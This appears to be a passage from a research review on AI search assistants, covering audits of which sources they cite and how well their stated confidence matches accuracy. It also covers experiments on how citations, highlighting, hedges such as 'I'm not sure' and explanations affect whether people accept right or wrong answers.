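Ordinary search results can also be more concentrated than an assistant's citations. In an audit by Xu and colleagues, the five most cited sites received 20 percent of the citations in AI Overviews, while the five most common sites accounted for 47 percent of the links on the first page of results. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, the sites cited in overviews averaged 0.73, and the first page as a whole averaged 0.61. But the first three links, where people may look first, scored 0.75, slightly above the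 overviews for the same searches.

Different assistants cite quite different sites. Liu and colleagues measured this with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of sites on both of two lists by the number on either:

overlap = sites on both lists ÷ sites on at least one list

Two assistants' top-20 lists of sites had an average similarity score of 0.20, about what two lists with seven sites in common would score (7 ÷ 33 = 0.21). The average is low partly because Chinese and Western assistants search largely separate parts of the web, though Google's AI search and xAI's Grok shared eight of their top ten sites. But Yang also found little overlap among three American companies. Models from the same company cited nearly the same news outlets, with similarity scores of 0.82 to 0.99 out of 1, while scores for models from different companies ranged from 0.11 to 0.58.

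Asking a second company's assistant usually brings in new sites, which makes it a better check than asking the first one again. But the two can still share errors. On the Hindi questions, chatbots from all four companies in the study made similar wrong substitutions.

### Does stated confidence match accuracy?

Researchers check a model's stated confidence by grouping its answers by confidence and counting how many in each group were right. A reliability curve plots the results. The numbers in this example are invented, for a model that gives 1,000 answers:

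| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| 75% | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| 95% | 700 | 560 | 80% |

If the model were perfectly calibrated, the first and last columns would match and the curve would be a diagonal line. The curve runs below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident. The gaps are 5, 15 and 15 points. Weighting each gap by its share of the answers gives an average of 0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.7 × 15 = 14 points, which researchers call the expected calibration error.

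The confidence figure is still of some use to a reader, because answers given 95 percent confidence are right more often than the others. But 140 of the model's 270 wrong answers are in this top group, so a reader who checks only the answers with lower confidence will miss more than half of the errors. Changing the label from 95 to 80 percent would fix the top group's calibration but leave the same 140 errors in it.

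An overconfident model can score worse than calibrated random guessing, as several leading models did in *ConfidenceBench*. The invented model's Brier score is 0.206, mostly because of its errors at 95 percent confidence. Someone who guesses at random on four-option questions and always states 25 percent confidence is right far less often, but gets a better score of 0.188 because their stated confidence matches their accuracy.

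Confident wording can mislead in the same way. In the Tow Center's test, ChatGPT misidentified 134 of 200 articles but signalled doubt in only 15 of its answers. The exact numbers are weak evidence about current assistants because they come from an early 2025 product doing an unusual task.

A test of the model alone would also miss errors that start with a missing or mismatched page, as most of the chatbots' errors on news questions did. To find out whether a confidence display is worth showing, a company would have to draw the reliability curve for the whole assistant, with search on.

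### The missing reader

None of these researchers watched anyone read an answer. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether errors in AI Overviews change what people believe or whether anyone looks for a correction. Yang's data come closest to showing how readers respond, because they came from a website where people compared two assistants' answers and could vote for the better one. The quality of the news outlets that an answer cited had no significant link with the votes, but people can prefer an answer without believing it or opening its sources.

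An auditor also counts every claim equally, though a reader may depend on only one. If an answer about leg cramps makes ten claims and gets one wrong, it scores 90 percent whether the error is in the year of a trial or the dose of magnesium.

Most readers don't open cited links, so they may find a bad citation just as reassuring as a good one. Those who do open the link and find no support may reject an answer that was right.

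## Experiments on citations and source displays

A link under an answer can reassure readers that a claim has support or help them find out that it is wrong. Researchers can separate these effects by showing people the same kinds of answers with and without sources. In two experiments, links made people trust answers slightly more, and bad links did not clearly reduce that trust. In a third, real and relevant links led people to accept fewer wrong answers. These results seem to conflict because the researchers measured different things and used different kinds of link.

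### Links and trust

Ding and colleagues recruited 303 people online in March 2024 and had each of them ask ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing. Each answer was at most three sentences long and had zero, one or five citations, shown as small numbers that revealed a web address when the participant hovered over them. Some participants got links that a Google search had found for their answer, while others got links from earlier participants' questions, which were unlikely to be relevant. After each answer, participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 10.

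Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five was not statistically significant, so the extra citations added little or no trust.

Relevant links raised trust by 0.39 points after adjustment for age, education and similar factors, but random links raised it by only 0.13. The researchers conclude that even random citations increase trust, but the evidence for that is weak. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that a difference of 0.13 could easily be chance. They also treated each person's ten ratings as if they came from ten different people, which makes small differences look more certain than they are.

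Participants hovered over a citation in only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, or about 10 percent. Showing more citations prompted more people to check, with 58 percent of those who saw five per answer checking at least once, compared with 25 percent of those who saw one.

People who checked a citation tended to trust the answer less. Doubt may have led them to check, or seeing the web address may have caused the doubt. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because participants chose when to check. When they checked a random citation, their trust averaged 7.55, about the same as for answers with no citation. Their trust in the chatbot's later answers didn't fall, so one irrelevant link doesn't seem to have reduced their trust in the chatbot overall.

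Li and Aral ran a much larger experiment that spring with 4,927 American adults (*Human Trust in AI Search*, 2025). Everyone read the same nine texts from Google's AI Overviews, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime and how often adults need vaccines. One group saw only the text, with a notice that AI had written it, and another group also saw clickable references. Participants rated how accurate, believable, biased, complete and trustworthy they found each answer. Li and Aral reversed the bias rating and averaged all five into a trust score from 1 to 7.

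References raised the score by 0.09 points, a small gain relative to how much ratings varied (about 8 percent of a standard deviation). The equivalent figure for one citation in Ding and colleagues' experiment was about 15 percent. References had a larger effect on people without a college degree and on people who worked outside the technology industry.

For seven of the nine questions, Li and Aral also made a version in which one link was broken or led to an irrelevant page. Trust was almost identical in the two versions, and they conclude that even invalid references increase trust. But each altered answer had only one bad link, and readers had to click on it to notice. The result therefore shows that people missed an occasional bad link, which is less alarming than trusting an answer whose links are all bad.

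More worryingly, references raised trust in one of Google's original answers even though it was partly wrong. The question was how governments fight inflation, and the answer included higher public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for falling prices. It cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

People who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each answer and made 0.33 more clicks. The click count covers the whole page, including the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source. The extra time came mostly in the first three answers. Even on the first answer, where people took the longest, a bad link didn't measurably lower trust.

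Another group saw coloured highlighting instead of references and was told that green meant Google Search had found similar content, while orange meant it had found different content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral call this uncertainty highlighting, although the colours showed agreement with web pages, not the model's confidence. The highlighting lowered trust by 0.16 points. Trust was 0.34 points lower when only orange appeared than when both colours did, so if the two versions were equally common, the orange-only version accounts for nearly all of the drop.

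The researchers highlighted claims in orange when other evidence contradicted them, and it would be sensible to trust those claims less. But participants rated whole answers, so we can't tell from the ratings whether they doubted only the orange claims or the rest of the answer too. They also spent five seconds less on each answer, which suggests that the colours didn't prompt much investigation.

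Another group read that a certain percentage of users had found information on the topic helpful, but the researchers had picked the percentages at random. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was low than when it was high, so the made-up ratings affected trust more than bad links did.

### Links and wrong answers

Neither experiment compared right answers with wrong ones. If most of the answers were right, a little more trust in them may have done no harm. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) compared right and wrong answers in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, an experiment with 308 American adults in August 2024.

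Each participant answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The researchers chose questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly. Participants first saw an answer from a fictional assistant called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but nobody told the participants this. An answer could come with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither. The links were real and relevant, and the linked pages were usually accurate. Participants could open them, but the researchers asked them not to search the web themselves.

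| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

When people saw only the answer, they accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the wrong answer to the chosen questions was usually the one people would have guessed. Links raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. Discrimination, the acceptance rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones, therefore rose from −11 points to 5. Even with links, people accepted two thirds of the wrong answers.

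Explanations made people accept more answers, both correct and wrong. They also seemed to make links less effective. Adding links lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 6 points when the answer had an explanation and by 10 points when it didn't, though this difference wasn't statistically significant. One possible reason is that people opened sources less often when they had an explanation (about 24 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent), but that difference could also be due to chance.

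The better display depends on how often the assistant is right. If people always behaved as they did in this experiment, then with an assistant that is right half the time, they would reach the right answer 52.6 percent of the time with links alone and 51.5 percent with links and an explanation. With an assistant that is right 90 percent of the time, the figures would be 69 and 74 percent. The two displays do equally well when the assistant is right about 57 percent of the time. Above that point, the explanation leads to more right answers, even though people catch fewer of the assistant's errors. But people would probably behave differently with a better assistant or easier questions.

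Participants clicked a link in about a quarter of the displays that had links. Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source and 45 opened one every time they had the chance. In a preliminary study, 16 participants thought aloud on a video call while using ChatGPT. Their click rate was higher, at 64 percent, perhaps because someone was watching.

People rejected 37 percent of wrong answers when they had opened a source, 24 percent when they had links but didn't open them, and 20 percent when they had no links. Even after opening a page that probably contained the correct information, they still accepted 63 percent of wrong answers. The comparison may also overstate the benefit of opening a source, because people who open sources may be more careful in general.

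People could see some errors without clicking on a source. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil put more than two thirds of South America's people there, but gave populations of about 213 million for the country and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70 percent of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83 percent of those with consistent ones. This resembles the check on content that Sperber and colleagues describe. However, the questions with contradictory explanations may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

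### Why trust rose while errors fell

Ratings and behaviour moved in opposite directions in this experiment. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate the justification each answer offered. For wrong answers without an explanation, adding links raised the rating from 2.8 to 3.9 out of 7, while acceptance of those answers fell by 10 percentage points. Participants' confidence in their final answers also rose, from 4.9 to 5.4, although most of those answers were wrong. From ratings alone, the researchers might have concluded that links make people more gullible. Similarly, people in the PaperTrail test trusted the model less but edited its drafts no more heavily.

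Links may help readers who open them while reassuring those who don't. If a quarter of readers open a link, it reduces errors overall only if their rate of accepting wrong answers falls by more than three times any rise in the rate among the rest. If a tenth do, as in Ding and colleagues' experiment, the fall has to be more than nine times the rise. Kim and colleagues' data contain no sign of such a rise, since people who left the links closed accepted wrong answers no more often than people who had no links. Reassurance may therefore affect how people rate answers more than which answers they accept.

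The links themselves also differed. A page of population figures can show a reader that the answer about Brazil is wrong, but a broken link or a recipe shows only that the citation is bad. The answer may still be right, so the reader has reason to look elsewhere but not to reject it. In Seo and colleagues' audit, 31 percent of citations failed on fidelity, so real assistants' links are probably less helpful than the ones in Kim and colleagues' experiment but far better than random ones.

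The request not to search the web probably made the links look more useful than they would be at home. Participants without links could rely only on hunches, and the researchers had chosen questions on which hunches were usually wrong. At home, a reader who doubts an answer can look it up whether or not it comes with links.

However, participants in all three experiments had little reason to check, because they received the same pay however well they judged the answers. By the checking rule, even a small effort isn't worthwhile when the possible loss is close to zero. People might open more links when their money or health is at stake. Habits may also have changed since 2024, when about a third of Li and Aral's participants had never used a generative search engine.

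### Where the sources appear

If links help mainly when people open them, a better layout might help more people. He and Liu (2025), in *Not All Transparency Is Equal*, compared five layouts with 394 American participants. Each participant discussed universal health care, the regulation of social media or gene editing with an assistant and then wrote a short essay. One group saw no sources. The others saw the title, website and a short extract of each source in one of four places:

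- a collapsed list that opened with a click
- a card that appeared when the mouse was over a citation
- a list at the foot of each answer
- a sidebar, level with the text that cited the source.

People moved the mouse over sources about 27 times with the footer list and 24 times with the sidebar, compared with 4 times with the collapsed list and 5 with the pop-up cards. Some of this was probably accidental, because a mouse crossing the screen is more likely to pass over a large card than a small citation number. People rarely clicked through to the original pages in any layout. They clicked most with the collapsed list, at 0.85 clicks per person, and least with the pop-up cards, at 0.32. The researchers suggest that the card's preview made people feel less need to open the page.

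Layout had little effect on how people rated the assistant. The researchers tested 48 effects on ratings such as credibility and satisfaction. Four were statistically significant, where two or three would be expected by chance.

He and Liu report that the footer and the sidebar reduced how much participants said they had learned, but that this effect reversed as the number of citations grew. The reduction is an estimate for a conversation with no citations, in which the sidebar would have been empty. By their figures, it disappears at about 26 citations for the footer and 24 for the sidebar. Conversations in their next experiment, which used the same model, averaged about 26 citations. If those in the first experiment were similar, the footer and sidebar made almost no difference to how much a typical participant felt they had learned.

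The sidebar was also the only layout that significantly increased agreement with the proposal participants were writing about. There is no agreed right answer on universal health care, so the increase could reflect either better understanding or simple persuasion.

For the follow-up experiment in *Seeing to Think?*, He and Liu (2026) dropped the group without sources and had 372 people write an essay that cited at least four sources. People with the collapsed list spent an average of 69 seconds reading the original pages, compared with 52 seconds for the sidebar, 41 for the footer and 23 for the pop-up cards. Trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between layouts, so designers can probably make sources more prominent, or make people do a little work to see them, without losing users' trust.

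A language model graded the essays for critical thinking. As the assistant cited more sources, grades rose with the sidebar but fell slightly with the collapsed list. The rise was largest in grades for combining information from several sources. The researchers suggest that a sidebar saves writers from having to keep track of the sources in their heads.

That is plausible, but the researchers didn't control how many citations each person saw. The number depended partly on what people asked and how long they kept asking, so those who saw many citations may already have been more diligent. An essay can also combine sources skilfully yet repeat a false claim the writer never checked. Neither layout experiment tested whether people rejected wrong answers.

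### What people should see when they look

When someone wants to check an answer, the assistant could show the whole source, the relevant passages or an explanation of why the answer is right. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared these options in an experiment with 162 people. They used three news articles about threatened animals. A language model had extracted five answers from each, such as where a study took place and what it found. The researchers replaced some of these with plausible false ones, so that on average 30 percent of the answers people saw were wrong. For instance, one false answer gave Canada as the location of a Scottish study of a rare bird.

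Each participant judged answers right or wrong with one of three aids: access to the full article, three passages that keyword-matching software had picked from it, or an explanation by a language model.

People accepted 71.5 percent of all answers with the full article, 64.7 percent with the passages and 86.5 percent with the explanation. They judged 85.7, 83.1 and 80.8 percent of the answers correctly, and those differences were not statistically significant. Similar accuracy can hide very different mistakes, however. Accepting a wrong answer raises the acceptance figure and lowers the accuracy figure, so the two together reveal how often it happened:

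share of wrong answers accepted = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) ÷ 0.6

For the explanation, this is (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6, or 59.5 percent. The rest of the accepted answers must have been right ones. The same calculation for all three aids gives these approximate figures:

| Aid | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination | Seconds per correct judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
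| Full article | 90.9% | 26.3% | 64.6 points | 45.8 |
| Three passages | 84.1% | 19.3% | 64.8 points | 33.0 |
| Explanation | 98.1% | 59.5% | 38.6 points | 25.4 |

With the passages, people told right answers from wrong ones as well as with the full article, and took over a quarter less time. They also rejected more answers, both wrong and right. The researchers suspect that people rejected an answer when the passages didn't contain enough evidence to confirm it.

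People were fastest with the explanation, but they accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as they did with the full article. They also trusted the model behind the answers more, at 5.4 out of 7 compared with 4.1, although its answers were no better. The instructions had described the explanation as a check by a different AI, so some participants may have thought the answers had already been checked. In fact, the researchers had told the explaining model to justify each answer. It sometimes objected anyway, but a model told to look for errors might have helped people more.

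The choice of aid mattered most for complicated answers. For simple facts, such as a location, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three groups. For lists and summaries, people were more accurate with the full article than with the explanation. Accuracy with the passages fell in between, and its gap from the full article could be due to chance. A short extract can easily miss part of the evidence for a summary, as many quotations did in the clinical test by Zhang and colleagues.

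These figures measure how well people can check when they look at the evidence. Irons and colleagues left out articles for which a participant had hardly used the aid, whereas most people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never opened a source. An answer also counted as right if it matched the article, so participants were checking fidelity to the article, not the article's accuracy.

Only these last two experiments measured how well people told right answers from wrong ones. Real, relevant links helped them do this better than a bare answer did, even though people opened the links only a quarter of the time. Passages from the source worked as well as the full text for people who read them. In both experiments, a fluent explanation made people accept more wrong answers. The best-supported design is therefore to show readers the original evidence and keep it separate from the assistant's argument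 for its answer. Neither experiment compared passages beside an answer with plain links below it, so it is still unclear how much passages would help ordinary readers who are free to ignore them.

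## Experiments on confidence displays

Unlike a citation, which readers can inspect, a confidence display gives them a verdict that they can believe, ignore or treat as a reason to check. In experiments, people generally believe an answer more when the display shows high confidence and less when it shows low confidence. This helps them only if the warnings appear mainly on wrong answers, or if a warning leads them to check the answer and find the error.

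### Labels handed out at random

Warren and colleagues published the largest of these experiments in October 2026. It included 5,151 American adults who used AI chatbots at least once a month. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering, correctly or incorrectly, a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The wrong answer about labetalol gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the right dose.

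Each answer came with one of six displays:

- no signal at all
- a high- or low-confidence label under the answer
- the same information in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85 or 30
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence of reassurance, such as "Plant experts agree", or of doubt.

The researchers assigned high and low confidence at random, so a wrong answer was as likely to look confident as a right one. Their experiment can therefore show how much a display influences people, but not how useful an accurate display would be.

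People rated an answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5 when the display showed high confidence and 3.62 when it showed low confidence, averaged over the four displays that gave a confidence level. The confidence level was chosen at random, but it affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was right, since right answers also averaged 3.77 and wrong ones 3.62. Both differences are small, about a sixth of a standard deviation, and the difference between right and wrong answers mainly reflects how hard the errors were to spot. The researchers found no sign that the confidence level affected ratings of right and wrong answers differently, so high confidence also made wrong answers, such as the dangerous dose, more believable.

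These figures compare high confidence with low confidence, so they don't show that adding a label makes people more trusting than showing none. Plain labels and source icons produced slightly more trust than percentages did, but no display differed significantly from an answer with no display. That comparison combines the high and low versions of each display, so a rise in trust from one could have cancelled out a fall from the other. Low confidence was also a weak warning, since the average rating stayed on the "accurate" side of the scale even when low confidence was shown.

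The researchers then told participants whether the answer was right. After that, the type of display no longer had a significant effect on trust. Trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. It fell further when the wrong answer had been shown with high confidence, perhaps only because that display had raised trust earlier. Few people get such a correction in real life, and someone who never learns that the dose was wrong keeps whatever belief she formed from the label.

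The experiment measured opinions of a single screenshot. Participants couldn't open a source, ask another question or act on the answer, and they had no chance to learn from experience that the labels were worthless.

### When a label improves discrimination

A label can make people more trusting without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose people accept *e* percentage points more answers when the label says high confidence than when it says low, and *e* is the same for right and wrong answers. The label then changes their discrimination by a simple amount:

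gain in discrimination = *e* × (share of right answers labelled high − share of wrong answers labelled high)

With random labels, the two shares are equal, so the gain is zero no matter how strongly people respond. The same applies to ratings. If Warren and colleagues had put high confidence on every right answer and low confidence on every wrong one, the gap in ratings between right and wrong answers would have grown from about 0.15 points to about 0.30.

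Labels on a real assistant would fall between random and perfect. The invented model from the earlier explanation of reliability curves labeled 560 of its 730 right answers (77 percent) and 140 of its 270 wrong ones (52 percent) with 95 percent confidence. Suppose its users know nothing about the subject and accept 90 percent of the answers with that label and 60 percent of the others. They would accept 83 percent of the right answers and 76 percent of the wrong ones, so the label would give them 7 points of discrimination.

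These users would accept 90 percent of both kinds of answers if the company labeled every answer high, and 60 percent of both if it labeled every answer low. Either change would alter how much they trusted the assistant without helping them tell which answers were wrong.

The formula leaves out the second way a warning can help, which is that it may prompt people to check. Checking can show whether an answer is right even if the warning is uninformative.

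### Highlighting that marked the errors

Spatharioti and colleagues tested a display whose warnings did appear where the assistant was wrong. Their first experiment measured how badly people do without such a display. In it, 90 people chose between pairs of SUVs by working out which had more cargo space for its length. Some used a GPT-3.5 assistant that gave no sources, and others used a conventional search engine.

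The assistant's users took about half as long as the search engine's users and did equally well on the first four pairs of vehicles. The researchers had picked the fifth pair because the assistant tended to get one vehicle's cargo space wrong. On that pair, 47 percent of the assistant's users chose correctly, compared with 93 percent of the search engine's users. The two groups still rated the results they got as equally reliable.

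In the second experiment, 120 people used an assistant to choose between vehicles in three pairs. One group saw each measurement marked in red if the model had given that number a probability of 50 percent or less, and in green otherwise. Another group saw only the red marks, and a third saw plain text. On the last pair, where the assistant's first answer was often wrong, 26 percent chose correctly with plain text, 53 percent with red marks alone and 58 percent with both colours.

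The highlighting worked mainly by getting people to ask follow-up questions. Among those who saw it and began by asking for the full comparison, 5 of 24 asked a meaningful follow-up question on the second pair, where the assistant was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the third pair. Of the 19 people who saw plain text and began the same way, only 2 followed up on either pair.

The researchers designed the task so that checking would help. They supplied the model with the true measurements for every query except the first one about the third pair. The model's errors therefore tended to come with low confidence, and anyone who asked again was likely to get the right figures. With an ordinary assistant, a second question may produce the same error, and some errors come with high confidence. The experiment also gave people few false alarms, so it hardly tested whether red marks would make them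 doubt correct answers. Even in these conditions, over 40 percent of the people who saw highlighting chose the wrong vehicle.

People rated the assistant's reliability at 4.1 out of 5 with plain text, 4.0 with both colours and 3.8 with red alone. These differences were not statistically significant, so here too the ratings did not reflect the improvement. In Li and Aral's experiment, by contrast, coloured highlighting lowered trust and people spent less time on each answer. The SUV buyers had a decision to make and could ask another question on the same screen, which may be why the colours led them to check more.

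### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

Highlighting worked less well on questions where the error was harder to locate. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested it alongside two other ways of making people more careful. They asked 400 people two logic questions from the American law school admission test, and had them estimate how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. Participants answered each question on their own, read advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. The researchers mixed good and bad advice, and paid a small bonus for right answers.

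One group saw plain advice. Another saw the same advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information". A third saw red and pink highlighting on words the model had given a low probability. A fourth saw the advice without its conclusion and had to work out which answer it supported.

The table counts only cases where the advice differed from a person's first answer. For the jars, advice counted as good if it was closer to the true number than the person's own estimate, and people counted as following it if they moved their estimate more than halfway towards it.

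| Task and display | Good advice followed | Bad advice followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic: plain advice | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Logic: disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Logic: highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Logic: no conclusion | 58% | 37% | 21 points |
| Jars: plain advice | 80% | 61% | 19 points |
| Jars: disclaimer | 74% | 53% | 21 points |
| Jars: highlighting | 80% | 58% | 22 points |
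| Jars: no conclusion | 45% | 45% | 0 points |

On the logic questions, highlighting reduced the share of bad advice that people followed by 18 percentage points. It also reduced the share of good advice they followed by 14 points, though this drop was not statistically significant. If that drop is real, highlighting mostly made people less trusting overall. The colours were probably a poor guide to the errors, because a low probability marks an unusual word, while a bad answer to a logic question usually has a flaw in its reasoning. In the SUV experiment, by contrast, the colours marked the numbers on which the choice depended.

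The disclaimer did best on the logic questions, which is surprising because it appeared under every answer and so gave no clue about which ones were wrong. It may have worked by making people reread the argument, since a logic question contains everything needed to check the answer. The disclaimer barely changed discrimination when people judged a photograph of a jar, which doesn't contain everything they would need. The result needs to be replicated because it was one of many comparisons and only just reached statistical significance. Each person also saw the disclaimer just four times, and Bo and colleagues acknowledge that people may stop noticing a warning that never changes.

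Withholding the conclusion also reduced reliance on bad logic advice. With the jars, though, people had to do a sum to find out what the advice recommended, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the trouble. They followed good and bad advice equally often, while spending nearly twice as long on it, relative to the time they spent on their first estimate.

All three methods made people rate the advice as less helpful, and highlighting also made them rate it as less accurate. People did not become better judges of their own decisions either. Across the logic questions, their confidence rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they made the right one. None of the methods significantly changed how often people's final answers were right.

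### Saying "I'm not sure"

An assistant can also express doubt in its own sentences. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw answers from a fictional search assistant, which included links, and all participants could search the web. Half of the assistant's answers were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, the hedge was impersonal, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

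| What people saw | Agreed with the assistant | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Answers without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| Some "I'm not sure" answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| Some "It's not clear" answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No assistant | 58.4% | 74.2% |

The calculation used earlier for the news articles about threatened animals is simpler here, because half of the answers were wrong:

share of wrong answers accepted = agreement − accuracy + 0.5

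By this estimate, "I'm not sure" reduced acceptance of wrong answers from about 67 percent to 52 percent, while people still accepted nearly all the right ones. The calculation is approximate because the table's figures come from statistical models, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that the gain came from less overreliance.

The hedges contained no information about which answers were wrong, so the gain must have come from how people responded to them. In the "I'm not sure" group, people reported doing their own web search for 34 percent of the hedged answers and 23 percent of the others. They were also about as accurate on the unhedged answers as on the hedged ones, which suggests that occasional hedges made them more careful with the assistant in general. The evidence for this explanation is incomplete, however, because the groups as a whole did not differ significantly in how often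 they searched.

People without an assistant did at least as well as any other group and took about half a minute less per question than those who saw unhedged answers. The hedges therefore mostly offset the harm done by an assistant that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate assistant, random hedges would lead people to check many more right answers, and the checking would help them less.

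The more effective phrase, "I'm not sure", was also the less popular one. People's willingness to use the assistant averaged 2.91 out of 5 with that phrase, 3.36 with the impersonal version and 3.25 without hedges. The impersonal version's effects on agreement and accuracy were not statistically significant. A company choosing between the two phrases by user preference would have picked the weaker warning.

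Small differences in wording can have large effects. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people would rely on a trivia answer, depending on the phrase that introduced it. The figure was 4 percent for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52 percent for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84 percent for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96 percent for "I am certain it's". The percentages all seem to be multiples of four, so there may have been only about 25 judgments per phrase, and the exact order of the phrases is uncertain. But a model that switches arbitrarily between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" could change whether many readers rely on its answers.

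### What readers infer from fluent prose

Most answers contain no such phrase, and readers then have to guess the model's confidence from the way it writes. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much they miss. They used a statistic called AUC:

AUC = the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one

AUC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. For three models, confidence calculated from token probabilities had an AUC of 0.75 to 0.78. When people read the same models' explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was right, their estimates had an AUC of only 0.59 to 0.60. The token probabilities were moderately good at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, but readers got very little of that information from the explanations.

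The researchers then had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever their actual confidence. People gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident. To simulate an assistant that expresses its confidence accurately, the researchers kept only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's confidence. People were better calibrated in those cases and better at telling right answers from wrong ones. No participant used an assistant whose wording was consistently accurate. Such an assistant might produce better results, because its users could learn that the phrases reflected its confidence.

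But the honest wording did not lead to more right answers. In the multiple-choice part of the study, people also chose an answer, using the model's response and their own knowledge. They followed the model 82 percent of the time. On the questions where they overruled it, they were right 33 percent of the time and the model was right 39 percent of the time. Knowing that an answer was doubtful didn't help people who had no better one, whereas the SUV buyers could ask again and people with medical questions could search the web.

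Errors in the model's own confidence estimates also limit what any display can achieve. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* cites a method that checks whether repeated answers agree in meaning, which had an average AUC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. At that level, a randomly chosen wrong answer will have higher confidence than a randomly chosen right one about one time in five.

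Showing people more of the model's reasoning doesn't solve the problem. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants could not verify the model's answers. Some saw its step-by-step reasoning, and others saw a summary of that reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. The reasoning and the later explanations, which the paper calls "persuasive but not informative", both made people accept more answers, correct and incorrect alike.

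In *Seeing the reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people check factual claims with the help of a model's reasoning. They varied whether the reasoning was correct and whether it sounded certain, uncertain or neither. Reasoning that sounded certain increased people's trust, confidence in their decisions and use of the model's advice, and reasoning that sounded uncertain reduced all three. Correct reasoning also increased all three, so people were not responding to tone alone. Whether the reasoning appeared at once, after a delay or on request made no significant difference.

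These results suggest that readers can sometimes judge reasoning on its merits, but that a confident tone makes reasoning more influential whether or not it is sound. In the formula, tone has a positive *e*, so it will improve discrimination only if the model sounds certain more often when it is right.

### Hedges in different languages

A phrase that works as a warning in English may not work in translation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 the same 7,494 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, and prompted them to express their confidence. When GPT-4o used strong wording, such as "I am 100% sure", it was wrong 11 percent of the time in English, 15 to 16 percent in French, German and Japanese, and 18 percent in Mandarin.

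GPT-4o also adapted to each language's habits. In Japanese, where speakers often soften what they say, 59 percent of its expressions of confidence were weak ones such as "I think", compared with about 4 percent in English.

To test that idea, the researchers recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, half in English and half in the other language, with the first words of an answer, and decided whether to rely on the answer or look it up. People relied more on answers that expressed any confidence, even weak confidence, in Japanese than in English. Hedges are so common in Japanese that readers probably take them as politeness. French hedges had about the same effect as English ones.

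Rathi and colleagues combined the two sets of results into one figure:

overreliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

Multiplying the error rate by the reliance rate gives 7.5 percent for GPT-4o in English (0.113 × 0.663) and 11.7 percent in Japanese (0.149 × 0.789). This assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones. That was true in the experiment because participants saw only an opening such as "I think it's" and never the answer, but someone who sees a full answer can reject an absurd one. The error rates and reliance rates also come from different kinds of question, so the comparison between languages is more informative than the percentages.

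The researchers also found that people rely on answers that express no confidence level even more than on strongly worded ones. They note that models seldom express confidence unless prompted. If these findings hold, leaving out a confidence display affects how much readers rely on an answer, because most will take a bare statement as a confident one.

### Doubt combined with a bad link

Real answers often contain both a hedge and a citation. One pilot study, *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering* (Sohn, Hong and Park, for a workshop in November 2025), has tested combinations of the two, and its results are preliminary. Six people answered quiz questions with a chatbot that gave wrong answers half the time. Some of its answers began with "I'm not sure", and each came with a link either to a page that supported it or to an unrelated one. Participants could open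 the link but couldn't search elsewhere.

Participants opened the link 70 percent of the time when the answer included "I'm not sure" and 30 percent of the time when it didn't. After opening it, they accepted 58 percent of the answers that the linked page supported and 16 percent of those where the page was unrelated. If expressing doubt more than doubles the rate of checking, it could make citations far more useful, since most readers otherwise don't open them.

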